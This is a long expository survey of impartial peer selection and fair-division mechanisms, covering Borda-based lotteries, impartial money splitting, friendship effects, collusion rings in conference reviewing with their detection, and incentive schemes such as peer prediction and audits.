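Kahng and colleagues asked how closely an impartial lottery can match an ordinary ranking rule. One such rule is the Borda count, which in a group of four gives three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last. Suppose the reports are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so that everybody has six points. If Ben (B), who wrote ABCD, writes BACD instead, he comes first with seven points. If he writes ACBD, he comes last with five. An impartial lottery must give Ben the same chance of each position in both cases, so in one of them it puts him in the wrong half of the ranking at least half the time. A similar example exists for any larger group, so no impartial rule can reliably place everybody near their Borda position.

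Kahng and colleagues therefore use a more forgiving test. For every pair of agents, they calculate the percentage of reports that rank one above the other. A lottery does well if it gives agents places that the ordinary rule would have given them after a small change in these percentages. Mistakes in near-ties like Ben's therefore don't count against the lottery. The change may differ for each agent, and it is an open question whether a single change could account for all the places at once.

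Their first mechanism splits the agents into random groups, and each group ranks everybody. An agent usually gets the place that some group other than its own gave it. With four equal groups, this happens three quarters of the time, and otherwise the place is close to random. Different groups may put different agents in the same place, so the organisers draw a complete ranking from a lottery that gives every agent exactly its intended chance of each place.

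The second mechanism draws a committee and reserves a different set of places for each member. With twelve agents and a committee of Ann, Ben and Carla, Ann can only come 1st, 4th, 7th or 10th, Ben 2nd, 5th, 8th or 11th, and Carla 3rd, 6th, 9th or 12th. If Ben and Carla together rank Ann second, she comes first, the nearest of her places. The committee then ranks the other nine agents to fill the remaining places. Committee members cannot affect their own places, and no two of them can get the same place.

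The proven guarantees require a very large number of agents. With a million agents and 41 groups, the first mechanism gives each agent at least a 90 per cent chance of a position that the ordinary rule would give it after changes of less than ten percentage points. With a committee of about 8,750, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that every agent is within about 8,750 places of such a position. For a thousand agents, the same formula gives a committee size of more than a thousand.

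Both mechanisms did much better in simulations with 8 to 40 agents whose reports varied randomly around a shared true order. They agreed with the reports on nearly as many pairs as the best possible ranking did, although the first mechanism's results varied a lot from draw to draw. Splitting the agents in half and alternating between the two halves' rankings, much as Xu and colleagues do for conferences, also worked well, but it has no comparable guarantee. Kahng and colleagues construct a case in which the ordinary rule puts an agent a third of the way down and the split method always puts it first or second.

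### Dividing a sum of money

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla have earned £2,100 together and all think they deserve it in the ratio 3:2:1. The simplest impartial rule lets each partner divide a third of the money between the other two. But Ann then gets £945 instead of £1,050, although nobody disputes her claim. De Clippel and colleagues therefore also require the rule to choose a division that fits all the reports whenever one exists.

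In their method, each partner reports only how the others compare, and Ann's share of the money is

1 / (1 + Ben's claim relative to Ann's, according to Carla + Carla's claim relative to Ann's, according to Ben).

Here it is 1/(1 + 2/3 + 1/3), or one half. De Clippel and colleagues prove that no other rule works for three partners. Whatever Ben and Carla report, Ann could make a report about the two of them that is consistent with theirs. The rule must then pay her the agreed share. Since her report cannot affect her share, she must get that amount whatever she reports.

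Suppose Ann now reports that Ben and Carla deserve equal amounts. She still gets £1,050, Ben gets £600 and Carla gets £420, which leaves £30. The rule pays out less than the full sum whenever the reports conflict. The partners have to give the remainder away or lose it, because any partner who received it could gain by changing the others' shares.

With four or more partners, the organisers can divide the whole sum impartially. They split it into as many equal parts as there are partners, and a different partner gets what is left of each part after the others receive their shares. When Ann is to get what is left, the organisers calculate the other shares without using her report, so she cannot affect the amount. This does not work with three partners, because only Ann's report compares Ben with Carla. With a fourth partner, Dan, the organisers can use his comparison instead.

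Suppose the four share £400. Ann, Ben and Carla all make reports that fit the ratio 4:3:2:1, but Dan says the other three deserve equal amounts. If two reports on the same pair count, the organisers average them. In the part where Ann takes the remainder, Carla says Ann deserves 4/3 as much as Ben and Dan says she deserves the same, which averages 7/6. Dan says Carla deserves as much as Ben, and Carla says Dan deserves a third as much. Ben therefore gets £100/(1 + 7/6 + 1 + 1/3), or £28.57. The other amounts follow in the same way:

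| Who takes the remainder | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | £36.43 | £28.57 | £25.00 | £10.00 |
| Ben | £32.00 | £31.33 | £26.67 | £10.00 |
| Carla | £33.33 | £31.58 | £25.09 | £10.00 |
| Dan | £40.00 | £30.00 | £20.00 | £10.00 |
| Total | £141.76 | £121.48 | £96.76 | £40.00 |

If Dan had agreed with the others, the totals would have been £160, £120, £80 and £40. His report moves money mainly from Ann to Carla, but he gets £40 either way.

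The organisers can combine the reports in other ways, such as taking the median or the largest ratio. De Clippel and colleagues simulated partners with honest but inaccurate opinions. The largest ratio worked best for four partners whose true shares were similar, and the average worked best for larger groups. But with the largest ratio, one hostile partner can push down another's share, while the median is much harder to abuse.

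Ranking people by shares decided in this way is not impartial. The fair-division website Spliddit uses the rule of de Clippel and colleagues and suggests it for deciding author order on scientific papers. Kahng and colleagues point out that an author can then move up by reducing a co-author's share. In the three-way split of £2,100, when everybody agrees on 3:2:1, Ben is second with £700. If he reports instead that Carla deserves ten times as much as Ann, Ann's share falls to £180 and Carla's rises to £677, so Ben moves into first place with his share unchanged.

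## What does impartiality leave unprotected?

Impartiality removes one reason to misreport, the wish to improve one's own result. It does not give agents a reason to judge carefully, and it does not stop them from favouring friends or trading votes.

### Why bother to be honest?

Under an impartial rule, an agent who cares only about winning has no reason to prefer an honest ballot to a random one. The usual reply is that people will name whoever they think deserves to win, and some models assume this. Olckers and Walsh mention 2002 work by Amorós and colleagues in which agents prefer to tell the truth whenever their report cannot affect their own chances. This is a reasonable guess about colleagues, since inventing a false opinion takes at least as much effort as writing down a real one.

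In a model by Alon and colleagues, agents also gain a small β whenever someone they truly support wins, which gives them a reason to vote honestly under a partition mechanism. Suppose the mechanism puts Ann in one group and Ben and Dan in the other, and Ann supports Ben but not Dan. Her ballot can't affect her own chance of winning, only whether she gains β. If naming Ben and leaving out Dan changes the other group's result, it can only change it in her favor. Honesty is therefore never worse than another ballot, and it is strictly better whenever it changes whether Ben wins, however small β is.

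The argument assumes that Ann would be equally pleased to see any of her nominees win. Suppose instead that she most wants Ben to win, would accept Dan and strongly opposes Eve. If Ann names only Ben, Eve may win, but if she also names Dan, he may beat Ben. Her best ballot now depends on how she expects others to vote, as in an ordinary election, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to her group's choice among the three. Random dictatorship avoids this problem because a dictator who cannot win does best by naming their favourite.

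A small β does not rule out bad voting habits either. If everyone names the longest-serving colleague, a single honest ballot does not change the result, so nobody gains by casting one.

Effort is harder to secure than honesty because careful reading takes time. Suppose winning the prize is worth £10,000 to Ann, and seeing a deserving person win is worth £100. If careful reading gives her a one in twenty chance of replacing a poor winner with a good one, it is worth £5 to her, which is little reward for an afternoon spent on eight proposals. An outside judge with no stake in the result would also have little reason to read carefully, so impartiality does not create the problem.

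Organisers can reduce careless evaluation by drawing a small jury from among the agents before anyone starts reading. A juror on a panel of nine has much more influence than one of a hundred voters, and the other 91 people don't have to read anything. The rule stays impartial even if everybody knows who the jurors are, because jurors cannot win. Organisers can also pay for careful reports, as the next section explains.

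### Friends and enemies

Agents may care who else wins, which helps when they want the winners to be deserving. But the business owners in India who ranked one another for grants favoured their friends and relatives. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, by Francis Bloch, Bhaskar Dutta and Marcin Dziubiński, examines what a selection rule can do about such loyalties.

In their model, a planner has one cash grant for a group in which some people are needy. The members all know who is needy, but the planner does not. Any two members are friends, enemies or neutral, and the feeling is always mutual. Members care first about their own chance of getting the grant. If that chance stays the same, they want their friends to have a better chance and their enemies a worse one, whether or not those people are needy.

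Honest reporting must now be the best choice even for a member who would willingly describe a rich friend as poor. Because members' loyalties do not depend on who is needy, the reasoning behind the equivalence of DSIC and impartiality applies again. A member's report on who is needy must not change the member's own chance of winning the grant or the balance between the total chances of their friends and of their enemies. It may still move the grant from one friend to another, from one enemy to another, or from one neutral person to another.

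If the planner knows who is neutral towards whom, the following mechanism meets these conditions:

1. Ask everybody which of the others are needy.
2. Rule out anyone whom a neutral colleague describes as not needy.
3. Give each remaining person a chance of 1/m. For Ann, m is the number of people who would survive step 2 if only the reports of Ann's neutral colleagues counted.

Ben's report affects only the chances of people towards whom he is neutral, and he does not care which of them wins. Ignoring some reports can only let more people through step 2, so each person's m is at least the number of people who actually survive. The chances therefore never add up to more than 1.

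Suppose Ann and Ben are enemies, Carla and Dan are neutral towards everybody, and only Ann is needy. Carla and Dan both confirm that Ann is needy. If only their reports count, nobody else survives, so m is 1 and Ann is certain to get the grant, and Ben cannot prevent it.

If there is a needy person, the mechanism always finds one when every two members have a neutral colleague in common. Without that condition it can fail. Suppose there are three people, Ann and Ben are neutral towards each other, and Carla is a friend of both. Again, only Ann is needy. Ann's report rules out Ben, but nobody can rule out Carla because nobody is neutral towards her, so she has a one-third chance of winning. Ann's chance is also only one third, because her one neutral colleague is Ben, and his report cannot rule out himself or Carla, so Ann's m is 3. A third of the time, nobody gets the grant.

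People who are not neutral can also act as judges. Someone who dislikes two candidates equally has no reason to lie about which of them is needy, but would like to rule out both. Bloch and colleagues remove this incentive by giving any unused chance of winning to a fixed member whom all the judges also dislike. A judge's enemies then have the same total chance of winning whatever the judge reports. A similar mechanism uses friends as judges and gives the unused chance to a common friend.

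Suppose the friend of a friend is always a friend, the enemy of an enemy is a friend, and the friend of an enemy is an enemy. Bloch and colleagues show that an honest mechanism can then always find a needy person in a group of four or more if and only if everybody is friends or the group divides into at least three camps that are neutral towards one another. A camp is a single person, a circle of friends, or two circles hostile to each other. With three neutral camps, any two people have a colleague in another camp who is neutral towards both. A group of just two circles of friends has no such mechanism, whether the circles are neutral or hostile to each other.

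These mechanisms also assume that everybody knows who is needy. One mistaken report from a neutral colleague is enough to rule out a needy person. The neighbours in Abidjan, whose rankings of one another were often circular, would probably make many mistakes.

### When the planner does not know who is friends with whom

Friendships are often private, and people who want to help a friend have a reason to hide them. Bloch and colleagues prove that if the planner does not know the relationships, no honest mechanism can always find a needy person in a group of four or more. With four people, the proof compares two situations:

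- In the *Ann situation*, only Ann is needy. She and Ben are enemies, and every other pair is neutral.
- In the *Dan situation*, only Dan is needy. He and Carla are enemies, and every other pair is neutral.

Suppose an honest mechanism always gives the grant to the needy person. If everyone describes the situation in which Ann is needy, Ann gets the grant. If she switches to describing the situation in which Dan is needy, she still gets it, because her own report cannot change her chance of winning. If Ben then switches too, she must still get it, since otherwise he could hurt Ann, his enemy, by lying.

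If everybody instead describes the Dan situation, Dan gets the grant. He keeps it, for the same reasons, if he and then Carla switch to describing the Ann situation. But both sequences end with the same four reports: Ann and Ben describe the Dan situation, and Carla and Dan describe the Ann situation. Ann and Dan would therefore both have to get the only grant. A planner who knew the relationships could avoid this contradiction by using a different rule in each situation.

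The planner can still do better than choosing a winner at random. One option is a form of random dictatorship, in which the planner randomly picks a member who cannot win, the dictator, and gives the grant to one of the dictator's needy friends, or to any of their friends if none is needy. The planner considers neutral people only if the dictator has no friends, and enemies come last. Friends must come first because a dictator who could choose any needy person would describe a friend as needy, whether or not that was true.

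The other option is to draw two members at random and let the rest choose between them by majority vote, with a coin toss for ties. People vote for a friend over a neutral person and for a neutral person over an enemy. If they feel the same about both, they can vote for the needy one. With only two candidates, nobody has a reason to vote for the one they like less.

The table shows the chance that the grant reaches a needy person in a group of 20, where each person has a 20 per cent chance of being needy and people who are not friends are neutral.

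| Friendships | Name from a hat | Random dictatorship | Vote between two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten pairs of friends | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Five circles of four | 20% | 49% | 36% |
| Everybody is friends | 20% | 99% | 36% |

Random dictatorship works well when people have many friends, because at least one of them is likely to be needy. If each person has just one friend, the grant goes to that friend whether needy or not. The pairwise vote can pick a needy person at most 36 per cent of the time here, because 64 per cent of the time neither of the two candidates is needy. If friends of friends are also friends, as described above, the pairwise vote is still the safer choice when the planner knows nothing about the group. It then always does better than drawing a name from a hat, while random dictatorship sometimes does no better.

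### Deals between agents

Even agents who are not friends can trade nominations, as when Ann promises to nominate Ben if he nominates her. Under top-k selection, keeping the promise can make her lose, because it raises a competitor's total. Under an impartial rule, her ballot cannot affect her own chances, so she can keep the promise without that risk.

Under the permutation mechanism, two agents can gain a lot by naming each other. Suppose there are 100 agents, and none of them thinks that anyone deserves the prize. If everybody leaves the ballot blank, the last agent in the random order wins, so each agent has a 1 per cent chance. If Ann and Ben instead name each other, whichever of them comes later becomes the candidate with a count of one, and nobody can displace that candidate, so Ann and Ben each win half the time.

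Alon and colleagues call a mechanism *group strategyproof* if no set of agents can misreport together so that all of them gain. Drawing k of the n agents at random meets this condition and is k/n-optimal. They prove that no group strategyproof mechanism can guarantee more than k/(n − 1), even if it has to withstand only pairs:

1. Suppose nobody nominates anybody. At least two agents, say Ann and Ben, then have a chance of at most k/(n − 1) each. If there were only one such agent, the chances of the other n − 1 would add up to more than k.
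2. Suppose Ann and Ben now nominate each other. They must not both gain from this, so at least one of them, say Ann, still has a chance of at most k/(n − 1).
3. Suppose Ann withdraws her nomination of Ben. Only her own ballot has changed, so her chance stays the same. She is now the only agent with a nomination, so the winners have at most k/(n − 1) nominations on average, when the best possible is one.

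With 100 agents and 20 places, the limit is 20.2 per cent, while a random draw guarantees 20 per cent.

In the proof's extreme case, two false nominations outweigh everything else because there are no honest ones. If the leading agents have dozens of honest nominations, a single pair has much less influence. The theorem also requires protection against every possible pair, and a mechanism that fails this requirement may still protect against some pairs. The partition mechanism stops members of the same group from helping one another, but Olckers and Walsh point out that members of different groups can still trade nominations.

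Their survey also describes a rule that makes collusion easy. An agency gives aid to anyone who claims to be poor and whose neighbour agrees. Confirming a neighbour's claim costs nothing, so a rich household can pay its neighbour to do so. In 2002 the economist Rai proposed limiting the budget for each pair of neighbours. If both claim to be poor, each gets half, and if they report that only one is poor, that one gets the whole budget. A household then loses money by falsely confirming its neighbour's claim, but only because the two are competing again.

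### Trading reviews at conferences

Most recent research on such deals concerns computer science conferences, where authors also review. Reviewers first *bid* by marking the papers they would like to read. The organisers then assign papers using software that combines the bids with an estimate of how well each reviewer's expertise matches each paper. Authors who want to review each other's work can therefore bid for it.

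According to *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), the organisers of AAAI-27, a large artificial intelligence conference, reported evidence that reviewers had coordinated their bids outside the system. The organisers banned assignments in which two people review each other's papers, and warned that offenders could have papers rejected without review or be barred for several years.

Reviewers now also recruit partners in public. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) collects social media posts in which reviewers ask strangers to bid on their papers and promise high scores in return. The strangers have no conflict of interest to declare, so the method of Xu and colleagues, which uses conflicts to divide a conference into two sides, would stop a pair from reviewing each other's papers only if it happened to put both on the same side.

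In Xing and Brian's model, two reviewers who dealt with each other only once would never agree to trade favourable reviews. Neither review can influence the other, so keeping the promise takes effort and risks punishment but brings nothing in return, and both reviewers can foresee this. Such deals can last because authors see the reviews of their own papers, major conferences have deadlines every few months, and members of the recruitment groups remember who cheated.

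Suppose a favourable review is worth 10 to its recipient, and the effort and risk of writing it amount to 4 on the same scale. Ignoring the small effort of bidding, the partners have reason to cooperate if they think there is at least a 40 per cent chance of the arrangement continuing to the next deadline. If a language model drafts the review and reduces the effort and risk to 1, a 10 per cent chance is enough. In a simulated population, Xing and Brian found that 68 per cent of reviewers could sustain such deals when they wrote the reviews by hand, and 92 per cent could with a language model's help.

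Xing and Brian also simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers. A deal between two people raised each one's chance of acceptance from 25.0 to 28.2 per cent. When 5 per cent of reviewers colluded using the most sophisticated tactics, 70 papers by honest authors lost their places. The average quality of accepted papers hardly changed, because collusion mostly decides cases near the cut-off and the replacements were almost as good. Organisers would see nothing wrong in their summary statistics, and all the harm would fall on those honest authors. Xing and Brian matched the size and acceptance rate of their conference to published figures, but had no data on the value of a publication or the risk of punishment, so the direction of their results is more reliable than the exact numbers.

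Larger rings can gain much more. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated 6,660 conferences of up to 10,000 agents. In a pool of 10,000 reviewers with random assignment, a ring of 20 got 0.24 per cent of its papers accepted through collusion. When the organisers granted 30 per cent of the ring members' bids for one another's papers, the figure was 71 per cent. The ring probably gained more than Xing and Brian's pairs partly because one partner can supply only one of a paper's three reviews, while 19 allies can supply all of them. Li and colleagues also prove that larger conferences are safer under random assignment, but that bidding gives a ring a minimum level of influence however large the conference grows.

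Zhou and colleagues used language models to simulate 140 reviewers, based on real researchers' profiles, who bid on and reviewed 100 invented papers. They ran the same conference with honest reviewers and with colluding ones. Collusion more than doubled the rate at which reviewers were assigned their partners' papers, and colluders scored those papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did. The effect on the conference as a whole was modest. The assignment rule gave the strongest bid a weight of four and the match in expertise a weight of at most one, so colluders would presumably gain less at a conference that relied less on bids.

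The ban on mutual reviewing does little in these simulations. Xing and Brian found that it cut the success rate of a pair's bids from 31 to 26 per cent. One partner can still do a favour at one conference and have it returned at the next, and three reviewers can avoid the ban altogether if A reviews B, B reviews C, and C reviews A.

Random assignment protects better against collusion. The organisers cap the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper, then draw the assignments by lottery. This reduced the success rate of the most sophisticated bids from 67 to 31 per cent, while honest reviewers' matches with their papers kept 97 per cent of their quality. Earlier research put the loss of quality at 5 to 15 per cent. The lottery also makes it hard for colluders to tell whether a partner has kept the deal, because a partner who does not get the paper may have lost the lottery or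 may never have bid. Xing and Brian therefore advise conferences to publish the cap, so that colluders know they cannot check on one another. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026) proposes a version of random assignment that is fast enough for very large conferences.

Organisers can also look for collusion rings after the reviews are in. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, remove a suspected group's reviews and compare the effect on the results with that of removing random groups of the same size. They tested this on scores from a 2021 machine learning conference, with artificial collusion added. If the organisers already suspected the right people, the combined tests caught most kinds of ring with about 20 members nearly every time.

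Finding an unknown ring among 6,385 reviewers was harder. A broad search caught about 80 per cent of the colluders, but nearly half of the people it flagged were innocent. When the ring was large, more than 90 per cent of the people a stricter search flagged were colluders, but it found only about a fifth of them. The method assumes that most reviewers are honest and that colluders have similar research interests. Pairs of strangers are far too small for the method to detect, and the four kinds of detector that Xing and Brian tried on rings and pairs also did badly. The best scored 0.32 on a scale where 1 means catching every colluder and accusing nobody else.

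## Can payments, audits or weaker guarantees do the job instead?

Impartial mechanisms make lying pointless by ignoring some reports, drawing lots or changing the number of winners. Organisers who dislike all of these can keep ordinary top-k selection and encourage honesty by compensating losers, rewarding reviewers who agree with one another, or checking reports and punishing liars. They can also settle for a rule under which honesty is best only while everyone else is honest.

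### Paying the losers

Suppose each of the two places in the four-agent example is worth £100, and the organisers pay £100 to every agent who does not get one. C then gains £100 whether it loses honestly or wins by marking B down, so it has no reason to lie. Alon and colleagues point out that such payments make top-k selection truthful, as long as agents treat the prize as equivalent to a sum of money.

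The organisers can save money by paying only the pivotal losers. D would lose whatever it reported, so only C needs compensation, and the total payment falls from £200 to £100. The rule is still truthful because whether an agent is pivotal depends only on the others' reports.

Sometimes every loser is pivotal. If 100 agents compete for one prize and all of them nominate one another, each has 99 nominations, and any loser could have won by leaving its ballot blank. The organisers then owe 99 payments, or £9,900, to award a £100 prize. No truthful scheme that only pays money out can cost less, because each loser could have gained £100 by lying and so must be paid at least that much to be honest. If the prize is itself cash, compensating these losers amounts to giving each of them the prize, as plurality with runners-up does when the nominations form a ring.

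The payment must also match what the prize is worth to each agent. If Carla values the prize at £150, a payment of £100 still leaves her a reason to underrate her rivals. If she values it at £60, she would rather lose, so she has a reason to overrate them. Organisers also can't always pay. Alon and colleagues were thinking of search engines and social networks, where security and accountability concerns usually rule out payments.

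If agents care a little about who else wins, the organisers can charge the winner instead. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total value and charges each agent for the value the others lose because of that agent. Suppose that in the office example winning is worth £100, and seeing one of your nominees win is worth £10. If Carla leaves Ben off her ballot, she wins, and Ann and Ben get £20 between them. They would have got £110 if Ben had won, so Carla pays the £90 difference. That leaves her with £10, the same as if she had named Ben and he had won. The mechanism always selects the agents with the most nominations, but here the winner pays back nine tenths of the prize.

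### A bonus for agreeing

Applicants for grants or telescope time already want a better place in the ranking, which the organisers control. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, proposed using it as the reward. Merrifield had been given three weeks to assess 113 applications for the European Southern Observatory. Under their proposal, each applicant ranks a handful of rival applications in the order they think the community would choose. The organisers combine these lists into one ranking using rank points. Applicants whose lists match the combined ranking well then move up a few places, those whose lists match badly move down, and those who send no list are disqualified.

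Merrifield and Saari score how well each applicant's list agrees with the consensus ranking, from 0 for exactly the wrong order to 1 for a perfect match. They simulated 100 applicants, of whom 85 judged competently, 10 ranked at random and 5 deliberately reversed their lists. The scores separated the three groups fairly well, and leaving out the worst referees improved the combined ranking. They also suggested comparing each applicant's list with a ranking made only from the other applicants' lists, so that nobody can shape the consensus they are judged by.

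The US National Science Foundation (NSF) based the pilot mentioned earlier on this scheme, using sensor research proposals submitted by October 2013. Under the rules in NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals*, each applicant in a group of 25 to 40 had 30 days to review and rank seven rival proposals, and anyone who missed the deadline was disqualified. An applicant whose ranking perfectly matched the group's had their own score raised by twice the average gap between neighbouring proposals, or about two places.

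The organisers measure the match by adding up how many positions each of the seven proposals is out of place. A perfect list scores 0 and a reversed one 24, and the bonus shrinks in proportion, reaching zero at 24. In NSF's own example, the group's order is A to G and a reviewer submits D, A, E, G, F, B, C. The total is 18, so the reviewer gets a quarter of the bonus, which is half a place. A list in random order scores 16 on average, so a reviewer who does not read the proposals still gains an average of two thirds of a place.

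*A radical change in peer review*, a brief news report, said that the trial saved NSF time and money and that the reviews seemed about as good as the usual ones. The quality of the reviews is an encouraging sign that applicants put effort into them, but it does not show whether applicants marked down their rivals.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, simulated the scheme before the trial, with 25 proposals and money for the best 15 per cent. Without a bonus, the applicant in fifth place, on the borderline, could raise their chance of a grant by as much as 30 per cent by submitting their list in reverse order. With the bonus, doing so lowered their chance by about 8 per cent. The bonus also distorted the chances of honest applicants by about 4 per cent, which Naghizadeh and Liu thought acceptable.

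They studied only a crude lie, however, and did not claim that honesty is always best under the scheme. A smaller lie can help an applicant. Suppose an applicant's honest list matches the group's ranking exactly, but they swap a close rival with the proposal just below it. The total rises from 0 to 2, which moves the applicant down a sixth of a place, while the rival loses one rank point. Scores range from 0 to 42, so in a group of 25 the average gap between neighbours is at most 1.7 points, and one point is worth at least 0.6 of a place on average. An applicant just behind that rival gains by lying. The scheme is therefore not impartial, as Lev, Lyon and Mattei (2024) note in *Impartial Peer Selection*.

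Two colluding applicants can do much better. In one of Naghizadeh and Liu's simulations, the eighth-placed applicant reviewed the sixth-placed proposal, ranked it first and reversed the rest of the list. This raised the partner's chance of a grant by nearly 30 per cent and lowered the helper's by about 0.3 per cent. The bonus matters little to an applicant who is unlikely to win anyway.

### Guessing the majority

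The most common objection to the scheme is that it rewards reviewers for predicting what the others will say. Economists call this a Keynesian beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investors to newspaper readers who win a prize for picking the faces that most other readers will pick. Suppose a reviewer thinks one of the seven proposals is brilliant but expects the others to put it last. If the reviewer ranks it first and the others do put it last, the total is 12 and the reviewer loses one place, which is half the bonus. NSF told reviewers to rank as the group would, so putting the brilliant proposal last would not break its rules.

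Merrifield and Saari thought this "conservative mediocrity" was perhaps the greatest danger of their scheme. They proposed telling all applicants to support exciting, speculative proposals, so that a reviewer who did so would expect to agree with the majority. This works only if reviewers believe the others will follow the instruction. Reviewers could also earn the full bonus by sharing any other habit, such as ranking proposals by the fame of the applicant's university.

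Unusual proposals can also suffer when everybody is honest. Naghizadeh and Liu simulated a proposal that half the reviewers overrated and half underrated. The split hurt a proposal that deserved third place, because high marks could add little to a score already near the top. It helped one that deserved ninth place, because only a lucky run of high marks could get it a grant. In both cases, the reviewers lost part of their bonus because they disagreed with one another.

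Even accurate reviewers of ordinary proposals can lose out by chance. A mediocre proposal that lands in several weak piles gets top marks and rises in the group's ranking. A reviewer who correctly ranks it near the bottom of a strong pile then seems to have judged badly. NSF had expected that if everyone reviewed well, all proposals would move up equally and the ranking would not change.

### Peer prediction

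*Peer prediction* also rewards people for how their reports relate to those of others, but its payments are designed so that if others are honest, even someone in the minority does best by being honest. According to Olckers and Walsh, the payments in the Indian grant experiment used one such method, which asks people for their own view and what they expect others to say. If the others answer honestly, a person's expected payment is highest when both answers are truthful.

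Simple payments for agreement can reward reviewers for misreporting their judgements. Suppose nine in ten submissions to a conference are acceptable, and each reviewer judges a submission correctly 80 per cent of the time. A reviewer who thinks a submission is weak should still expect another reviewer to call it acceptable 62 per cent of the time, so the reviewer earns more by calling it acceptable too.

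*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem disappears for rankings under a fairly natural assumption. The mechanism matches each reviewer with a random partner and pays for every pair of items that both rank in the same order. A reviewer cannot play safe by praising everything, because a ranking must put one item of each pair below the other. If the two items are equally likely to be better, and reviewers order a pair correctly 80 per cent of the time, a reviewer who reports honestly agrees with an honest partner 68 per cent of the time, and one who reports the opposite order agrees 32 per cent of the time.

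The assumption has two main parts. Before reading, reviewers must have no reason to expect one item to be better than another. After reading, each must be more likely to see two items in the right order than in the wrong one. Several standard statistical models of ranking satisfy both. Chen and colleagues prove that if the other reviewers are honest, an honest report gives a reviewer at least as good a chance as any other report of earning any given amount or more. This holds for cautious reviewers as well as those who care only about their average pay, and reviewers may differ in accuracy.

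Honesty may not be a reviewer's best choice when the items come with reputations. For example, a reviewer who finds a famous laboratory's paper weak may do better to hide this if everybody expects the paper to be the best. Reviewers could also match perfectly by agreeing to rank papers alphabetically. Chen and colleagues show that honesty is the most profitable pattern among those that ignore the items' labels, but real proposals carry titles and often names.

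Competitors create a more serious difficulty. Naghizadeh and Liu note that many of these mechanisms assume that the people who report do not care what the organisers do with the reports. Suppose a grant is worth £10,000 to Ann, and swapping Ben with the proposal below him raises her chance of winning by 5 percentage points, which is worth £500 to her. With the figures above, the swap costs her 36 per cent of the payment for one pair, so deterring her would take a payment of about £1,400 per pair. Seven proposals form 21 pairs, so each reviewer could earn up to £29,000, nearly three times the value of the grant. Chen and colleagues tested their mechanism on artificial rankings and on data about people's preferences for sushi, and neither test included reviewers who were competing with the items they ranked.

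### Checking the reports

When organisers can find out the truth at some cost, they can use peers' reports for most decisions and check only a few of them. In a 2002 scheme by Rai that Olckers and Walsh describe, an aid agency investigates only when a household claims to be poor and its neighbour disagrees, and then punishes whichever of them lied. The threat of punishment may stop everyone from lying, so that the agency never has to investigate. But the agency would not catch neighbours who agree to lie together, and it would investigate honest neighbours who disagree. If people know as little about one another as the residents of Abidjan did, the agency would investigate often and punish many honest mistakes.

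Olckers and Walsh also describe a method by Chakraborty and colleagues for students who grade one another. The instructor marks a few scripts and puts them in every student's pile without saying which they are. In their experiment, 69 students each graded five classmates. If the instructor had already marked two of the five scripts, a student who unfairly marked down one of the five at random would have a 40 per cent chance of being caught. A student who was caught would gain nothing from the lie, because the instructor's mark would stand. The method needs a correct mark for comparison, which a funder cannot supply for a research proposal. Students could also identify the marked scripts by comparing their piles, since these would be the ones they had in common.

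An audit can make honesty the best strategy even when the rule is not impartial. In a model of criminal networks by Bao and colleagues, also covered in Olckers and Walsh's survey, the authorities pick a suspect, ask them to name someone else, investigate both and fine only the worse offender. The rule is not impartial, because the name a suspect gives affects whether they are fined. But suspects have the best chance of escaping the fine if they name whoever they think is most guilty. The equivalence between honesty and impartiality does not hold here because a suspect's opinion about who is guilty is also a forecast of what the investigation will find, so it changes how much they expect to gain from each answer.

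Requiring evidence can limit lies without any punishment. Baumann considers employees who must support their claims, so they can exaggerate only up to a point. Suppose nobody can push a score more than two points from the truth, and the best employee deserves a 9 and the second-best an 8. If both exaggerate their own scores as much as they can and their rivals understate them as much as they can, their claims are 11 and 10 and their reviews are 7 and 6. The best employee still ranks first on both.

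### Telling strategy from error

Organisers can look for patterns of manipulation even without a correct answer to compare reports with. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh designed a test that, as Olckers and Walsh explain it, asks whether a person's report improved that person's own position by chance or through manipulation. In the rank-points version of the four-agent example, C can rank A, B and D in six ways. Two of them win C a place outright, two leave C tied with B, and two make C lose. One winning list from C is weak evidence of manipulation, because a careless judge who ranked at random would submit one a third of the time. But if at least 15 out of 20 agents in C's position submitted a winning list, carelessness would be a poor explanation, since chance would produce that result only about once in 6,000 trials.

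Honest rankings are not random, and some will look strategic. A student near the bottom of the class who honestly ranks the best work first also ranks their closest rivals last, which is usually the best strategy for a dishonest student too. A fair test therefore has to compare the rankings with those that honest judges would give the same work. Such a test can more easily show that a group contains manipulators than prove that a particular person is one.

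Clumsy lies are also hard to catch this way. In Stelmakh and colleagues' experiment with 55 students, described earlier, many gained nothing by reversing their lists, so their own positions gave little sign that they had lied. When their opponents could also manipulate, no single lie was best any longer, because each student's best list depended on what the others did. Olckers and Walsh suggest that organisers might use this complexity, since people who can't work out which lie would help them may prefer to be honest. That would protect an occasional contest better than a yearly one, where applicants can learn from experience.

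### Honest if the others are

The rewards of peer prediction make honesty the best choice only when the others are honest. Economists call a rule *ex post incentive compatible* if honesty is the best response to honest reports, whatever those reports turn out to be. This is weaker than being strategyproof, which requires honesty to be best even when others lie. Olckers and Walsh use an example to explain how much easier the weaker condition is to satisfy. Three people all know that Ann is best, Ben second and Carla last. Ann reports that Ben is better than Carla, and Carla reports that Ann is better than Ben. These two reports put Ben second, whatever he says.

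Suppose three people compete for two prizes. Each person compares the other two, and the top two win. If the three comparisons form a cycle, the organisers draw two winners by lot. The table shows what happens if one person lies.

| Who lies | The lie | Result | Effect on the liar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | Carla is better than Ben | Ann, Carla, Ben | Still wins |
| Ben | Carla is better than Ann | Circle | Chance falls from 1 to 2/3 |
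| Carla | Ben is better than Ann | Ben, Ann, Carla | Still loses |

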